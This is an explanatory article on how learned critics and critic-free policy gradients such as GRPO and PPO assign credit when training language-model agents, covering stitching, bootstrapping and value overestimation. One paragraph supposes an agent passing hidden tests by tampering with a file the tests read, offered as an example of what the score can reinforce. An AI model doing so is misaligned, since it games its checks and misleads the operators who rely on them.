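# Do learned critics generalize task rewards differently from policy gradients in language-model agents?

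## What does a learned critic do in training an agent?

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task in steps. At each step, it writes a command, search query or message and reads the response. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and each update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. On long tasks, the score usually arrives only at the end, for example when code passes or fails its tests. The training method then has to convert that single score into an adjustment for each step the agent took, which is called the credit assignment problem.

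The simplest methods make every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt went well and less likely if it went badly. Other methods train a second model, a critic, to predict the reward still to come from the agent's current state, and use its predictions to judge individual actions. A critic could ideally combine what several failed attempts got right and credit an early step for a reward that comes later. But its predictions can be wrong, and the agent may then learn from the errors. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early training from human feedback relied on critics, that the open-source community largely dropped them after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without one, and that interest has since returned.

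### The task as states, actions and one reward

An agent's task is usually described formally as a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The discount factor is set to 1 here, so it has no effect. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For an agent, the policy is the language model, and training tries to maximize the expected total reward.

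For a model answering a question without tools, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the question plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Appending the token gives the next state, with no chance involved. If a checker scores only the finished answer, every token before the last earns a reward of zero.

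Training an agent adds an environment that responds to the model's actions. In the terminal tasks that Wei and colleagues used, a small open model runs shell commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests on the final state of the machine determine the reward. The agent sees the output of its commands but not the machine's full state, so the process is only partly observed and the policy has to work from the history of what it has seen. The training code also has to separate the agent's own actions from the text that the environment returns. In *CriticSearch* (2025), a mask excludes the search engine's text from the update, so the agent learns only from the reasoning, queries and final answer that the model wrote.

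The designer can define one action as a token, a turn (everything the model writes before the environment next replies) or a chunk of fixed length. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definitions carry over unchanged from tokens to chunks, and uses chunks of 10,000 tokens. The choice determines how many steps lie between an early action and the final reward. The first action of a 30-turn attempt is 30 steps from the end if a step is a turn, and possibly tens of thousands if a step is a token.

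### Credit without a critic

The oldest of the methods still in use is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. From one attempt with final reward $R$ it estimates the direction in which to change the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(R - b(s_t)\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the parameter change that would make action $a_t$ more likely, and the bracket sets the size and sign of that change. $R$ is a Monte Carlo return, the reward observed by the end of the attempt. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the expected reward. With no baseline and a reward of 1 or 0, a success makes every action it contains more likely, and a failure produces no update. With a baseline of 0.25, failures also make their actions less likely.

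Subtracting a baseline does not change what the method optimizes, so long as $b$ does not depend on the action about to be taken. The probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, and a sum that is always 1 has a gradient of zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The baseline therefore cancels on average, whatever its value, and a good one only reduces noise.

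Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline by brute sampling. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had the model answer each question 64 times and compared each answer with the rest of its group. In the plainest version the credit is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

for every token $t$ of attempt $i$. If two attempts in eight succeed, each token of the two successes gets +0.75 and each token of the six failures gets −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, nobody learns anything.

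The original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation and by the length of the answer. Liu and colleagues showed that both divisions distort the objective. Dividing by length reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, and dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. In groups of eight, a question with one success gets about 1.5 times the weight of a question with four. Without the two divisions, GRPO is REINFORCE with the group mean as a baseline, plus a safeguard from PPO (below).

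Shao and colleagues left out the critic for two reasons. A critic is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, so it needs a comparable amount of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last token is scored. They also tried GRPO with a separate reward model that scored each reasoning step, which gave different credit to tokens within the same answer. The uniform credit therefore comes from having one reward and no critic. Scoring each step can give finer credit without a critic, but nobody can do that for most long agent tasks.

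### What a critic predicts and how it learns

A critic can estimate either of two quantities. $V(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$ if the current policy carries on from there, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same after first taking action $a$. With a single final reward of 1 or 0, both are simply chances of success. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. When the action alone determines the next state, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$, so the advantage of any step before the last is the change in the chance of success, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) proved in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that when the environment's reply is partly random, this difference still equals the advantage on average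 over the replies, provided $V$ is accurate.

To train $V$, one can take every state in a finished attempt and move the critic's prediction towards the reward that the attempt eventually earned. That is a Monte Carlo target. The alternative is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves $V(s_t)$ towards the critic's own prediction one step later:

$$\text{Monte Carlo: } V(s_t) \leftarrow R \qquad\qquad \text{TD: } V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_{t+1})$$

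Only the last step of an attempt has the real reward as its TD target. The targets for earlier steps use the critic's own estimates in place of the outcome, which is called bootstrapping. If the critic were a table with one value per state, the first pass over an attempt could teach it only about the last state, the second pass could teach it about the state before that, and so on backwards. Bootstrapping is useful when different attempts pass through the same state, because the prediction there draws on all of them. For a single attempt it seems needlessly indirect, since the outcome is already known.

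Designers face the same choice again when they compute the advantages that train the policy, and a setting called lambda ($\lambda$) lets them mix the two answers. Write $\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ for the change in the critic's prediction at step $t$, and count the value of a finished attempt as its reward $R$. The estimate of Schulman and colleagues is then

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

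At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, the observed outcome minus a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ only $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ remains, and the outcome of the attempt directly affects only the last step.

Methods that use a critic can differ in how much the policy learns from it and in how the critic itself is trained. Wen and colleagues report that lambda was about 0.95 in early training from human feedback and is very close to 1 in today's methods for tasks with checkable answers. Values between 0 and 1 are easy to misread because the weight on the observed outcome shrinks by a factor of lambda with every remaining step. At 0.99 per token, the outcome has a weight of about 0.00004 in the credit for a token 1,000 places from the end, and practically all the rest of that credit comes from the critic's estimates. Wei and colleagues deal with this by raising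 lambda as attempts grow longer, which keeps the smallest weight on the outcome roughly constant. That weight is about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51 in their three settings. They also use a separate lambda, fixed at 1, to train the critic, so it learns from real outcomes even where the policy learns mostly from the critic.

### Four uses of a critic

GRPO and plain REINFORCE don't use a critic. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) does, and it covers two of the remaining three cases, depending on lambda. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a family of policy gradient methods. Its main contribution was clipping, a safeguard for taking several update steps on the same batch of attempts. The objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and offers no further gain once that ratio has moved more than, say, 20% in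 the favoured direction. GRPO keeps this clipping but drops the critic, which PPO trains alongside the policy with a squared-error loss to help compute advantages.

At $\lambda = 1$, PPO uses its critic only as a baseline. The critic can make learning steadier, but by the cancellation argument above, it cannot change which behaviour the updates favour on average. When $\lambda$ is below 1, PPO bootstraps by including the critic's predictions for later states in the credit it assigns to actions, so errors in those predictions can push the policy in a wrong direction.

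Wen and colleagues use an extreme form of bootstrapping. Their method restarts from a partial solution, samples several continuations of 10,000 tokens, and uses the critic to score the point where each one stops. Training then makes continuations that score above their group's average more likely. On problems where the critic has proved accurate enough, the attempt need not be finished. The critic's scores therefore determine which continuations the update favours, but only among those the policy has already produced.

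Q-learning lifts that last restriction. It has no separately trained policy. The critic learns $Q(s,a)$, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest score. The critic's training target contains the same maximum:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The maximum covers every action available in the next state, including actions that no attempt took there. Methods that use the critic's scores to choose or rank actions are called value-based. They can also use a wider range of data, because the target needs only a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, from any source. Levine and colleagues call training off-policy when part of the data comes from earlier policies, and offline when all of it comes from a fixed log. GRPO and PPO, by contrast, need attempts from the current policy or a very recent version.

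PPO is a policy gradient method that uses a critic, so critics and policy gradients are better seen as two ends of a range. An experiment comparing PPO with GRPO compares two methods within that range, which are similar when $\lambda = 1$, and provides little evidence about Q-learning.

### A task in five steps

Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and hidden tests score the result 1 or 0. At the start of the task, it has a one in four chance of success. In one group of four attempts, one succeeds, so the group mean is 0.25. One of the failures goes as follows, with values invented for illustration on the assumption that the critic is accurate.

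| Step | $V$ before | $V$ after | GRPO | Critic as baseline ($\lambda=1$) | Bootstrapped critic ($\lambda=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the failing test | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| 2. Finds the faulty function | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.25 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 3. Rewrites it and breaks another feature | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| 4. Reruns only the first test | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
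| 5. Submits | 0.05 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

GRPO gives all five steps the same negative advantage. The bootstrapped critic gives a negative advantage to the rewrite and a positive one to finding the function. Its five entries add up to −0.25, which is the reward the agent got minus the reward it could expect at the start. In the middle column, even a perfect critic, used as a baseline, gives finding the function a negative advantage, because $0 - V(s_t)$ can never be positive. When the reward is 1 or 0, a baseline can therefore change how strongly each step of a failure is penalized, but it can't give any of those steps a positive advantage.

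The methods differ in the same way on the successful attempt. Suppose the agent opened the wrong file at step 2, which lowered its chance of success from 0.30 to 0.20, and then recovered. GRPO gives that mistake a credit of +0.75, a baseline critic gives it +0.70, and a bootstrapped critic gives it −0.10.

In the long run, GRPO also teaches the agent to look for the function. Attempts that find it at step 2 succeed 60% of the time, so over many groups that step receives an average credit of 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35. This positive credit emerges only from averaging over many attempts, whereas the critic assigns it within a single attempt.

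Bootstrapped credit is only as accurate as the critic's predictions, though. Suppose the critic had not detected the broken feature and put the chance of success after step 3 at 0.70. The harmful rewrite would then get a credit of +0.10, and the harmless step after it would get −0.65. If the same critic were used as a baseline, it would still penalize step 4 too heavily in this attempt (−0.70 instead of −0.10), but that error cancels over many attempts, and the rewrite would keep its credit of −0.60.

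### Three things "generalize" can mean

Because this attempt failed, the critic must have learned the 0.60 after step 2 from other attempts that found the function and went on to succeed. This is generalization across attempts, in which the outcome of one attempt changes the credit that steps in another receive. In its strongest form, called stitching, the agent solves a task by joining parts of different attempts that it never saw together.

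A training method generalizes across time when it uses a reward at the end of an attempt to change the credit given to a step near the beginning. GRPO assigns the same number to every step. A bootstrapping critic passes the reward back through a chain of predictions, which can assign credit much more selectively, but an error in any prediction can make the credit for earlier steps wrong. How GRPO's noise compares with the critic's errors as tasks grow longer is an empirical question.

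In machine learning, "generalization" more commonly refers to how a model handles situations absent from training. A policy trained with GRPO, which uses no critic, generalizes in this sense because it is a neural network, so an update on one repository changes what the agent does in the next. A critic is also a neural network, and it will return a number for a state or an action unlike anything in its training data. In an unfamiliar situation, the policy may not choose the actions that the critic rates highly.

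A method may do well in one of these senses and badly in another. A critic that connects attempts well on familiar tasks might still give high scores to nonsense on unfamiliar ones, and one cannot distinguish these two effects from a benchmark average.

### Why the choice matters to whoever sets the score

An operator who can check only whether the hidden tests passed doesn't rate the agent's individual commands, so the training method determines how much credit each one gets. An agent might pass the tests partly by legitimately repairing the code and partly by tampering with a file that the tests read. The operator's score is then 1 under every method, but how strongly the update reinforces the tampering depends on how the method distributes that score over the steps.

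When a critic does more than supply a baseline, the operator's judgement also reaches the policy indirectly, through the critic's predictions. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the system treated the critic as reliable on about 70% of the sampled problems by step 200, and ran full attempts and had them graded on only a quarter of those. At that stage, roughly half of the sampled problems could produce policy updates without a new verdict from the grader. The grader was itself a language model marking mathematical proofs, so the policy was learning from the critic's predictions of another model's marks.

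## Can a critic combine parts of failed attempts into a successful one?

An agent may fail at a long task many times before it first succeeds, and each failure may contain useful steps. Whether a critic can combine them into a success depends on how its training passes value from one state to another and on when it treats moments from different attempts as the same state.

### Two attempts that meet at a hub

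Suppose a log contains two attempts. In the first, the agent goes from the start to a hub, takes a bad action there and gets a reward of 0. In the second, it reaches the same hub from somewhere else, takes a good action and gets a reward of 1. Neither attempt goes from the start to success. What value should a critic assign to the move from the start to the hub?

Take the critic to be a table with one entry for each action in each state. A Monte Carlo critic averages the final rewards of the attempts in which the agent made that move. Only the first attempt qualifies, so the value is 0. A TD critic instead uses the value of the state that the move leads to. If it averages over the actions in the log, then

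$$Q(\text{start}, \text{to hub}) = V(\text{hub}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 0.5$$

and if it takes the maximum over actions, as Q-learning does, then

$$Q(\text{start}, \text{to hub}) = \max(0, 1) = 1$$

The two TD answers are predictions about different agents. An agent that goes to the hub and then picks each action as often as it appears in the log will succeed half the time, while one that always picks the better action will succeed every time. In both calculations, the first attempt gains value from the second because both pass through the hub.

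The maximum is more useful for finding a new route, but it relies on a single score. If the second attempt succeeded by luck, the maximum would pass that attempt's high score back to the start as if the success were due to skill. It would also pass back an inflated score for an action never tried at the hub.

Even a Monte Carlo critic can combine attempts to a small extent. Both attempts passed through the hub, so its estimate of $V(\text{hub})$ is also 0.5. Training $V$ this way and then computing the policy's advantages at $\lambda = 0$ gives the move to the hub a credit of $V(\text{hub}) - V(\text{start}) = 0.5 - 0 = +0.5$, although the attempt containing that move failed. Wei and colleagues used a similar setup. But the effect reaches back only one step. The start still has a value of 0, so an earlier action that leads there gets no more credit than one that leads to a dead end. A critic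 trained with TD would give the start a value of 0.5 and could pass that value back to earlier states.

### Fresh attempts find the same route

A policy gradient trained only on these two attempts would not learn the route, because the only attempt that moved from the start to the hub failed, so that move gets no positive credit.

Policy-gradient training normally keeps sampling new attempts, though, and the second attempt has already made the good action at the hub more likely. Suppose the agent moves from the start to the hub in half of its attempts and takes the good action there one time in ten. One attempt in 20 then succeeds, and the update makes both steps more likely, so the agent ends up with the same route that the critic found. If successes from elsewhere have already raised the chance of the good action to one in two, one attempt in four succeeds.

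A critic can therefore learn from two old attempts what a policy gradient would learn by running the agent again. This may save little in a fast simulator, but it saves more when attempts are slow or expensive and when a task requires combining parts of many attempts. If success takes five good actions in a row and the agent chooses each one time in ten, it needs about 100,000 new attempts for one success. A critic could find the sequence in a log where each good action occurs in a different attempt, provided that each piece ends in a state where the next begins and at least one piece ends in a reward. When developers have only a fixed log, the agent can't run again to collect the missing attempt.

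### Connecting states and goals that never occurred together

Researchers use "stitching" for several abilities. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) distinguish three in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. The first is finding a good path that is rare in the log. TD helps with this because it can assemble more examples of the path from pieces. The second is evaluating a policy other than the one that produced the log and improving on it repeatedly. They attribute this ability to Q-learning alone, and it accounts for the difference between 0.5 and 1 at the hub. The third, which the study examines, is connecting a state to a goal when no attempt contains both, and even averaged TD can do this.

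Their argument starts from a world of five states. Some attempts go from state 2 to state 3 and others go from 3 to 4, but none goes from 2 to 4. The log comes from several policies $\beta_h$, and one can blend them into a single policy that acts in each state as the originals did there on average:

$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\, p(h \mid s)$$

Here $p(h \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $h$ was acting, given that the agent is in state $s$. An older theorem implies that the blended policy visits every state as often as the original policies did overall. Ghugare and colleagues prove that it can still visit different pairs of states within one attempt. For example, it sometimes goes from state 2 to state 4, which the original policies never did. More data from those policies would not supply the missing pair, because they have zero probability of producing it. Ghugare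 and colleagues define stitching as generalization from the pairs in the original attempts to the pairs that the blended policy can produce.

This explains why we should not expect a popular family of supervised methods to stitch. These methods take a state and an action from the log, treat a later state of the same attempt as the goal, and train a network to predict the action from the state and the goal. The best-known of them, Decision Transformer, can also use a desired total reward in place of a goal. This training gives a guarantee only for state-goal pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs. The supervised network has never seen an example with state 2 and goal 4, whereas a TD critic can pass value back from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformer. It cites experiments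 by Kumar and colleagues (2022) in which conventional value-based methods did better on tasks that required stitching.

Ghugare and colleagues had to build new datasets to test the argument, because most of the test pairs in the standard maze benchmark for stitching already occurred in the training data, so a method could score well without stitching. In their own mazes, each data-collecting policy moved only within its own region, and the test required reaching a goal in a different region. Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler method of the same family, both performed poorly. Training Decision Transformer on ten million steps instead of one million improved its results little, and adding layers had no effect.

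Their remedy changes the training examples and needs no critic. It groups similar states into clusters, then sometimes replaces the goal in a training example. In the hub example, the first attempt supplies the example "from the start, with the hub as the goal, move to the hub". The procedure finds another state in the hub's cluster, in this case the second attempt's visit to the hub, and picks a later state from that attempt, such as the successful end. The new example is "from the start, with the successful end as the goal, move to the hub". A supervised learner can then learn the first half of a route that no attempt followed.

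This augmentation improved RvS on five of six maze tasks. On image-based tasks, it improved RvS in all four cases and Decision Transformer in three of four. The largest improvement in any environment was a factor of 2.5. In one image-based task, each policy used to collect data picked up one of two keys, for a reward of 1, and the target at test time was a total reward of 2. This resembles the way long agent tasks require combining partial successes.

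The method needs a measure of distance between states, and wrongly matching two states would create a training example for a route that doesn't exist. For images, plain distance between the inputs worked better than Ghugare and colleagues had expected. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that goal augmentation is still limited when one agent has to handle many tasks with visual or other high-dimensional states.

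*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) reports similar results for learning from logs, again outside language tasks. It trained models on logs that contained only mediocre attempts. The models that learned by supervised prediction never exceeded the best return in the logs, but the version with Q-learning did so using the same logs. The paper presents this as strong evidence of stitching, which means combining parts of different attempts, but a higher return alone doesn't show which parts the model combined.

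Both studies compare value-based learning with imitation. Neither tests REINFORCE or GRPO, which would collect new attempts. The closest link to these methods is that REINFORCE without a baseline starts by imitating the successful attempts when it has only a fixed log with rewards of 0 and 1. Its first update, like imitation, therefore can't combine parts of failed attempts into a successful one. A policy gradient can make up for this later only by sampling new attempts.

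### Monte Carlo critics can stitch too

In the hub example, where the critic stored its values in a table, bootstrapping let it combine parts of failed attempts. In a large task, attempts rarely pass through exactly the same state, so even a TD critic has to rely on its network to give similar values to similar states. A Monte Carlo critic uses the same kind of network, so it might also be able to combine attempts. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, therefore tested whether bootstrapping is needed.

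They distinguish two kinds of stitching. In exact stitching, the training data contain a path from the starting state to some waypoint and a path from that same waypoint to the goal, but no path that goes the whole way. The hub example is exact stitching. In generalized stitching, the available paths don't share a waypoint. One ends at one state and the other begins at a different one, so the critic has to connect the paths by treating those two states as similar.

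The test world is a square grid on which an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target positions. The agent can move in four directions, lift a box or put one down. There are no walls, and the agent can always undo a move, so it can't get stuck. The number of states still grows quickly, from 560 possible arrangements of three boxes on a 4×4 grid to more than a million of eight boxes on a 5×5 grid.

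The two main set-ups differ in what training leaves out:

- **Quarters** tests exact stitching. During training, all boxes start in one quarter of a 6×6 grid and have to go to an adjacent quarter. In the test they have to go to the diagonally opposite quarter, which the agent could reach by making two familiar transfers in succession.
- **Few-to-Many** tests generalized stitching, mostly on a 5×5 grid. During training, some boxes already stand on their targets and the agent moves the rest. In the test no box starts on a target, so the agent has to move them all.

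The set-ups also differ in which box arrangements the agent can meet during the test. In Few-to-Many, every arrangement it meets could also have occurred in training, and only the combination of arrangement and goal is new. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call such a test closed. Quarters is open when there are several boxes, because the agent may leave some in the intermediate quarter while it carries another to the final quarter, and training never produced boxes spread out like that. An agent can therefore fail in Quarters because the arrangement is unfamiliar or because it cannot combine the two transfers.

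The agents collected 500 million steps of experience, and each result combines five training runs. The TD method in Quarters was DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. With one box, DQN was nearly perfect in both training and test. Two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) and a Monte Carlo version of C-learning, did much worse in the test than in training even in this simplest case. With more boxes, only DQN had any success in the test, and its success rate fell to 0% with four boxes. The researchers found that agents increasingly failed by carrying a box to the final quarter too early, which led to boards that had never occurred in training.

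The Monte Carlo critics did far better in Few-to-Many. CRL still performed well in the test after training that required moving only three of the four boxes. In a version with three boxes, one of them already in place during training, four of the five methods showed only a small drop from training to test, and the TD version of DQN showed almost none. The exception was DQN trained on Monte Carlo returns, whose low success the researchers attributed mainly to poor exploration.

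Then they enlarged the critic from two hidden layers of 256 units to two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each. This raised test performance and narrowed the gap between training and test for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. They conclude that the critic's size matters more for stitching than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. But a network design meant to respect distances between states made CRL worse.

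That conclusion is well supported for closed tests, but the larger critics were run only on Few-to-Many. TD had its clear lead on Quarters and eventually failed there, and it remains unknown whether a larger critic would change either result. The Quarters comparison also compares DQN with two quite different algorithms, so the training target isn't the only difference. On Few-to-Many, C-learning and DQN were each run in both versions. The results were similar for the two versions of C-learning but very different for those of DQN, for a reason that may have little to do with stitching.

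Differences in training may explain why the benefit of size seems to conflict with what Ghugare and colleagues found when they added layers to Decision Transformer. They trained an imitator on a fixed log, whereas the agents on the grid kept collecting experience and chose actions using a critic's scores. A larger network can help a critic judge familiar boards with new goals without helping an imitator act on state-goal pairs absent from its training.

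Every method in the study uses a critic, which is the most important limit on the comparison with policy gradients. "Monte Carlo" here describes how the critic learns. The agent samples its actions according to $Q$ and has no separately trained policy. So the study shows that a value-based method can stitch without bootstrapping, at least on closed tests, but not that GRPO can. A GRPO policy is also a network that may treat similar boards alike, and it might bridge some of the same gaps, but nobody trained one on this grid.

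### When the state is the whole history

Two attempts on the grid can at least reach the same board, but two attempts by a language agent are unlikely to reach the same state. *STEP* (2025) uses a typical definition of the state: the task description, the interaction history and the current observation. Two attempts that open the same file after different commands are therefore in different states, because their histories differ. They can't reach the same state later either, because later steps only add to their histories.

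Under that definition, the hub is no longer a single shared state. The log contains "start, then hub", followed by a reward of 0, and "elsewhere, then hub", followed by a reward of 1, and a table would have a separate entry for each. TD would give the first entry a value of 0 and copy this to the move from the start, the same value Monte Carlo would give it. Taking the maximum over actions wouldn't help, because the good action was never taken after "start, then hub".

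Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, worked out how serious this is for learning from a fixed log. They analysed a cautious form of value learning that performs close to the theoretical optimum when the agent sees the full state. When it has only histories, the bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{N}}$$

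multiplied by factors for the length of the task and the quality of the data. $N$ is the size of the dataset and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the environment could give only ten different replies at each step, a 30-step task would already have at least $10^{30}$ histories, and no log could cover them.

This is a worst case, in which the critic learns nothing about one history from another. Most of a history is usually irrelevant to what the agent should do next. Hong and colleagues show that if summaries of the histories preserve their value, the number of summaries replaces $|\mathcal{H}|$ in the bound, with an added error for imperfect summaries. To encourage such summaries, they propose a training penalty that pushes the network to represent two histories as close together when the same rewards and the same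 kinds of continuation follow from them.

The penalty helped in a first-person maze where an ordinary critic had trouble. Half of the data came from random movement and the rest from a policy that solved the task 60% of the time. Starting from the room farthest from the goal, a policy that imitated the best 40% of the attempts earned an average reward of 0.12. Conservative Q-learning, a critic-based method, earned 0.43 without the penalty and 0.58 with it.

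Hong and colleagues also ran a language task, the word-guessing game Wordle, training a transformer on logged games played by people. The score is minus one for each wrong guess. Imitation scored −2.83, while a critic-based method called ILQL scored −2.21 without the penalty and −2.19 with it. The measure that the penalty targets fell steadily even when ILQL was trained without the penalty, so on this task the critic learned to treat equivalent histories alike without being trained explicitly to do so.

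Wordle is an easy case for that kind of learning. A game has at most six guesses, and its history reduces to a short list of relevant facts about letters. A terminal session contains error messages, file listings and abandoned ideas, any of which might matter 40 turns later. A pretrained language model may start out better at this than the randomly initialized transformer that Hong and colleagues used, but it also has far more text to compress.

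A critic can also treat different situations as the same. In one of the gridworlds, the path the agent took at the start tripped a switch that moved the goal. Agents could later stand on the same square with the same view while the goal was in different places, and these cases could be distinguished only by their histories. The ordinary critic sometimes took the wrong path at the start, probably because its network had discarded the relevant part of the history. In software work, a file edit at turn 3 can have the same effect as the switch. Two sessions may show the same output at turn 20 although only one of them still has a working configuration. If a critic gives both the same value, it will credit the steps that led to the broken configuration for success that is only possible from the working one.

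### Joining attempts without a learned critic

In some text environments, the designer can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which moments count as the same state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) did this with a critic-free policy gradient called GiGPO. GiGPO runs a group of attempts at one task, finds states that occurred more than once, and compares the actions the agent took in each state by the reward that followed, with later rewards counting for less.

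GiGPO's example comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item on a results page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another, it goes to the next page of results and fails. All three actions started from the same page, so GiGPO can compare them. It ranks the first item above the second because success followed sooner, and ranks "next page" last. GRPO would have given both clicks in the successful attempt the same credit. GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and by more than 9% on WebShop.

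GiGPO compares attempts at the states they share, but it doesn't carry value further back. Each visit still gets the outcome of its own attempt, so the move from the start to the hub would keep its 0. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, added the missing part. Their method, CRBC, merges the eight attempts of a group into one graph, counts how often each action led from one state to another, and solves for the values that are consistent with those counts:

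$$V = (I - \beta M)^{-1}\, b$$

$M$ contains the observed frequencies of moving from each state to each other state, $b$ contains the discounted frequency of moving straight to success, and $\beta$ is the discount, set at 0.98. The solution is the averaged TD answer, propagated as far back as the graph allows. In the hub example it is 0.5, slightly reduced by the discount. CRBC then computes how much better each action is than the average at its state and adds this advantage to GRPO's usual credit. It keeps the values in a table for each group instead of training a network to predict them, and discards the table after the update.

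This makes it possible to measure separately what value propagation contributes in a text environment. On ALFWorld, with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, Ren and colleagues report these success rates:

| Credit for each step | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| One number per attempt | 76.56% |
| Plus comparison at shared states, by observed outcomes | 92.97% |
| Plus one round of passing value back | 92.97% |
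| Plus three rounds | 93.75% |
| Plus as many rounds as needed | 96.09% |

Comparing actions at shared states raises success by about 16 percentage points, and joining attempts over longer chains adds about three more. The second gain is uncertain because it corresponds to only four of the 128 attempts in each validation run, and changing other settings had about as large an effect. For example, with full propagation but no discount, success was 93.36%, close to the result without any propagation.

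The experiments also offer evidence on whether to average outcomes or take the best one. A rival method, GraphGPO, builds the same kind of graph but scores states by the shortest observed route to success, which corresponds to the answer of 1 at the hub. Ren and colleagues object that a single lucky or unusual route can then determine a state's value. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GraphGPO reached 90.10% on ALFWorld and CRBC reached 96.88%. For an agent that will soon collect fresh attempts, an estimate of what it currently achieves may be a safer guide than the best of eight attempts. With a fixed log, the case for averaging could be weaker, because averaging would tie the agent to the behavior of whoever produced the log.

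PPO, the only method compared that has a learned critic, reached 54.30% with the smaller model, well below GRPO's 77.73%. This suggests that having a critic may not be enough to combine parts of failed attempts into a successful one. But the comparison is between whole training methods, so it doesn't show whether PPO's critic passed value between attempts.

All these graph methods depend on the rule for matching states. CRBC requires an exact match of the current observation and excludes the recent interaction records, although the policy sees them in its prompt. In ALFWorld, the observation includes the agent's location, what it is holding, what has happened to each item and which commands are available. That covers most of the past information that could matter. The designers could write such a short description because they knew how the simulator worked, but a software repository has no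 equivalent.

*STAPO* (2026) matches structured observations exactly but groups free-text observations by similarity, which finds more matches but risks false ones. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) lightly cleans up the text and then accepts only exact matches. If a state has too few visits or its outcomes vary too little, its method falls back on a single credit value for the whole attempt, as GRPO does. On open-ended tasks, most steps would probably get this fallback.

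A learned critic needs no matching rule, so it could help most on these tasks if it learns which histories are equivalent. LMRL-Gym, a benchmark of text games, includes tasks that require stitching. An experiment closer to Quarters would train an agent to locate faults in some tasks and to repair already located faults in others, then test it on tasks that require both. Running GRPO and a bootstrapped critic on the same number of attempts would show whether the critic can combine the two skills, and whether GRPO's policy network can too.

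## Why do critics overrate actions that were never tried?

A learned critic also scores actions whose outcomes were never recorded, and some of those scores will be too high and others too low. These errors might do little harm if the scores were averaged. But Q-learning takes the maximum, so the step that finds the good action at the hub also favors actions whose scores are too high.

### One known action and a hundred guesses

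Suppose the log contains a single action at some state. It is worth 0.5, and the critic has learned that value correctly. The agent could also take 100 other actions that no attempt has tried there, each really worth 0.2. The critic's estimates for these are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages

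$$0.2 + 2.5 \times 0.2 = 0.7$$

An agent that follows the critic will almost always pick an untried action and get 0.2 when it could have had 0.5. The size of the problem depends on how many untried actions there are:

| Untried actions | Average of the highest estimate among them | Chance that one of them beats the logged action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 99.9% |
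| 10,000 | 0.97 | practically 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.17 | practically 100% |

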